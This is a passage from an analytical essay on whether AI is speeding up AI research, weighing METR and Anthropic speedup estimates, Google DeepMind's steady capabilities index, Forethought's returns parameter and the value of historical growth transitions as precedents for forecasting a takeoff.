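Anthropic's staff informally estimate an increase of about twelvefold, which roughly agrees with the calculation. Limits on experiments can be a strong bottleneck. On Cotra's assumptions, if researchers couldn't run more experiments, improving algorithms ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much labor, even before ideas become harder to find.

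On the first step, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, faster work on algorithms has a large effect on overall progress. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms can be the main source of progress even if finding them depends on computing power, so his account is compatible with both Cotra's argument and Tadepalli's.

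### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup of its own in October 2026, when it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

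The rate held steady despite AI help. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the same safety report: AI writes more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

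The two statements may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort just to keep the same pace, and AI could supply that effort without progress speeding up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, after the period the report covered. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, though, and Google has an interest in sounding successful.

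The results from the two companies suggest that AI's effect on the pace of research varies a good deal between laboratories, or that their indexes measure different things. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It excludes the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so progress there could accelerate without affecting the loss.

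### Why the new measurements should count for more

For forecasts of the next year or two, these measurements deserve far more weight than the old transitions because they concern the process that forecasters want to predict. METR could compare the pace before and after in the same unit, which nobody can do for sex or culture. Its staff could also ask how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from computing power. The estimate could have come out at 1, meaning no speedup, and something close to that happened at Google DeepMind.

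Suppose that findings like METR's are three times as likely if a tenfold speedup is coming as if it isn't, which is a cautious figure because a twofold speedup is possible without a tenfold one. In the earlier calculation, such findings would raise the forecaster's probability from 20 percent to 43 percent. A forecaster who had first allowed for the list of transitions would start at 22 percent and end at 46 percent, so the precedents would change the final probability by only three percentage points.

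The measurements are much less informative about what happens after AI takes over most of the research. If Forethought's *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 89 percent as long as the one before, and if it is 0.8, about 119 percent as long. Over one or two doublings, the noise in benchmark scores could easily hide this difference, so a year of progress at twice the old speed is compatible with both values. But after ten doublings, the next one would take less than a third as long as the first if *r* is 1.2, and almost six times as long if it is 0.8.

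Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies to METR's result, which likewise describes one short stretch of the curve. Cotra writes in the subtitle that, by a "naive extrapolation", superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also covers only a year, and bottlenecks in experiments, power or chip production might appear only when research is much faster than now.

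Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, set at about twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The threshold applies whether the company observes that pace or only expects it. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks, from her reading of METR's report, that Anthropic has already crossed it.

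Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. If several laboratories reported these figures regularly, researchers could see whether AI research progresses faster when AI performs more of it. They could also begin to estimate *r* at higher levels of automation, but they would still have to extrapolate to full automation.

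### What remains for the precedents

People who still find the old transitions useful see them as protection against giving a large change in growth almost no chance. A forecaster who has known only steady growth might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 over a century. The economic growth rate has risen by a large factor once or twice in the 120 centuries since people began farming, a crude frequency of about 1 or 2 percent per century. Hanson counts in doublings of output, which makes the frequency higher still. The precedents should therefore raise this forecaster's estimate by a factor of ten or more, though they would hardly change the estimate of someone who starts at 20 percent.

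This protection matters in practice because very low starting odds can make people dismiss good evidence. A measurement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 0.3 percent, but it raises 2 percent to about 6 percent. Greenblatt's low estimate for 2026 shows that even experts who study the mechanism closely can expect too little change, although nobody has shown that thinking about farming would have improved his forecast.

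The opposing argument is that a weak pattern becomes irrelevant once researchers can measure its supposed cause. If they knew *r* for AI software and how much computing power the necessary experiments would take, knowing how sex affected ancient evolution wouldn't improve their forecast. They don't yet know either quantity for the later stages of a takeoff. But nobody has derived a value of *r* from the old transitions either, so the precedents can't replace the missing measurements.

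Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different forecasters. Someone who assumes that a century of steady growth must continue can learn from the transitions to farming and industry. But if a forecaster already takes a large speedup seriously and wants to know whether it will be threefold or a thousandfold, the next assessment of an AI company will be more informative than another list of transitions.
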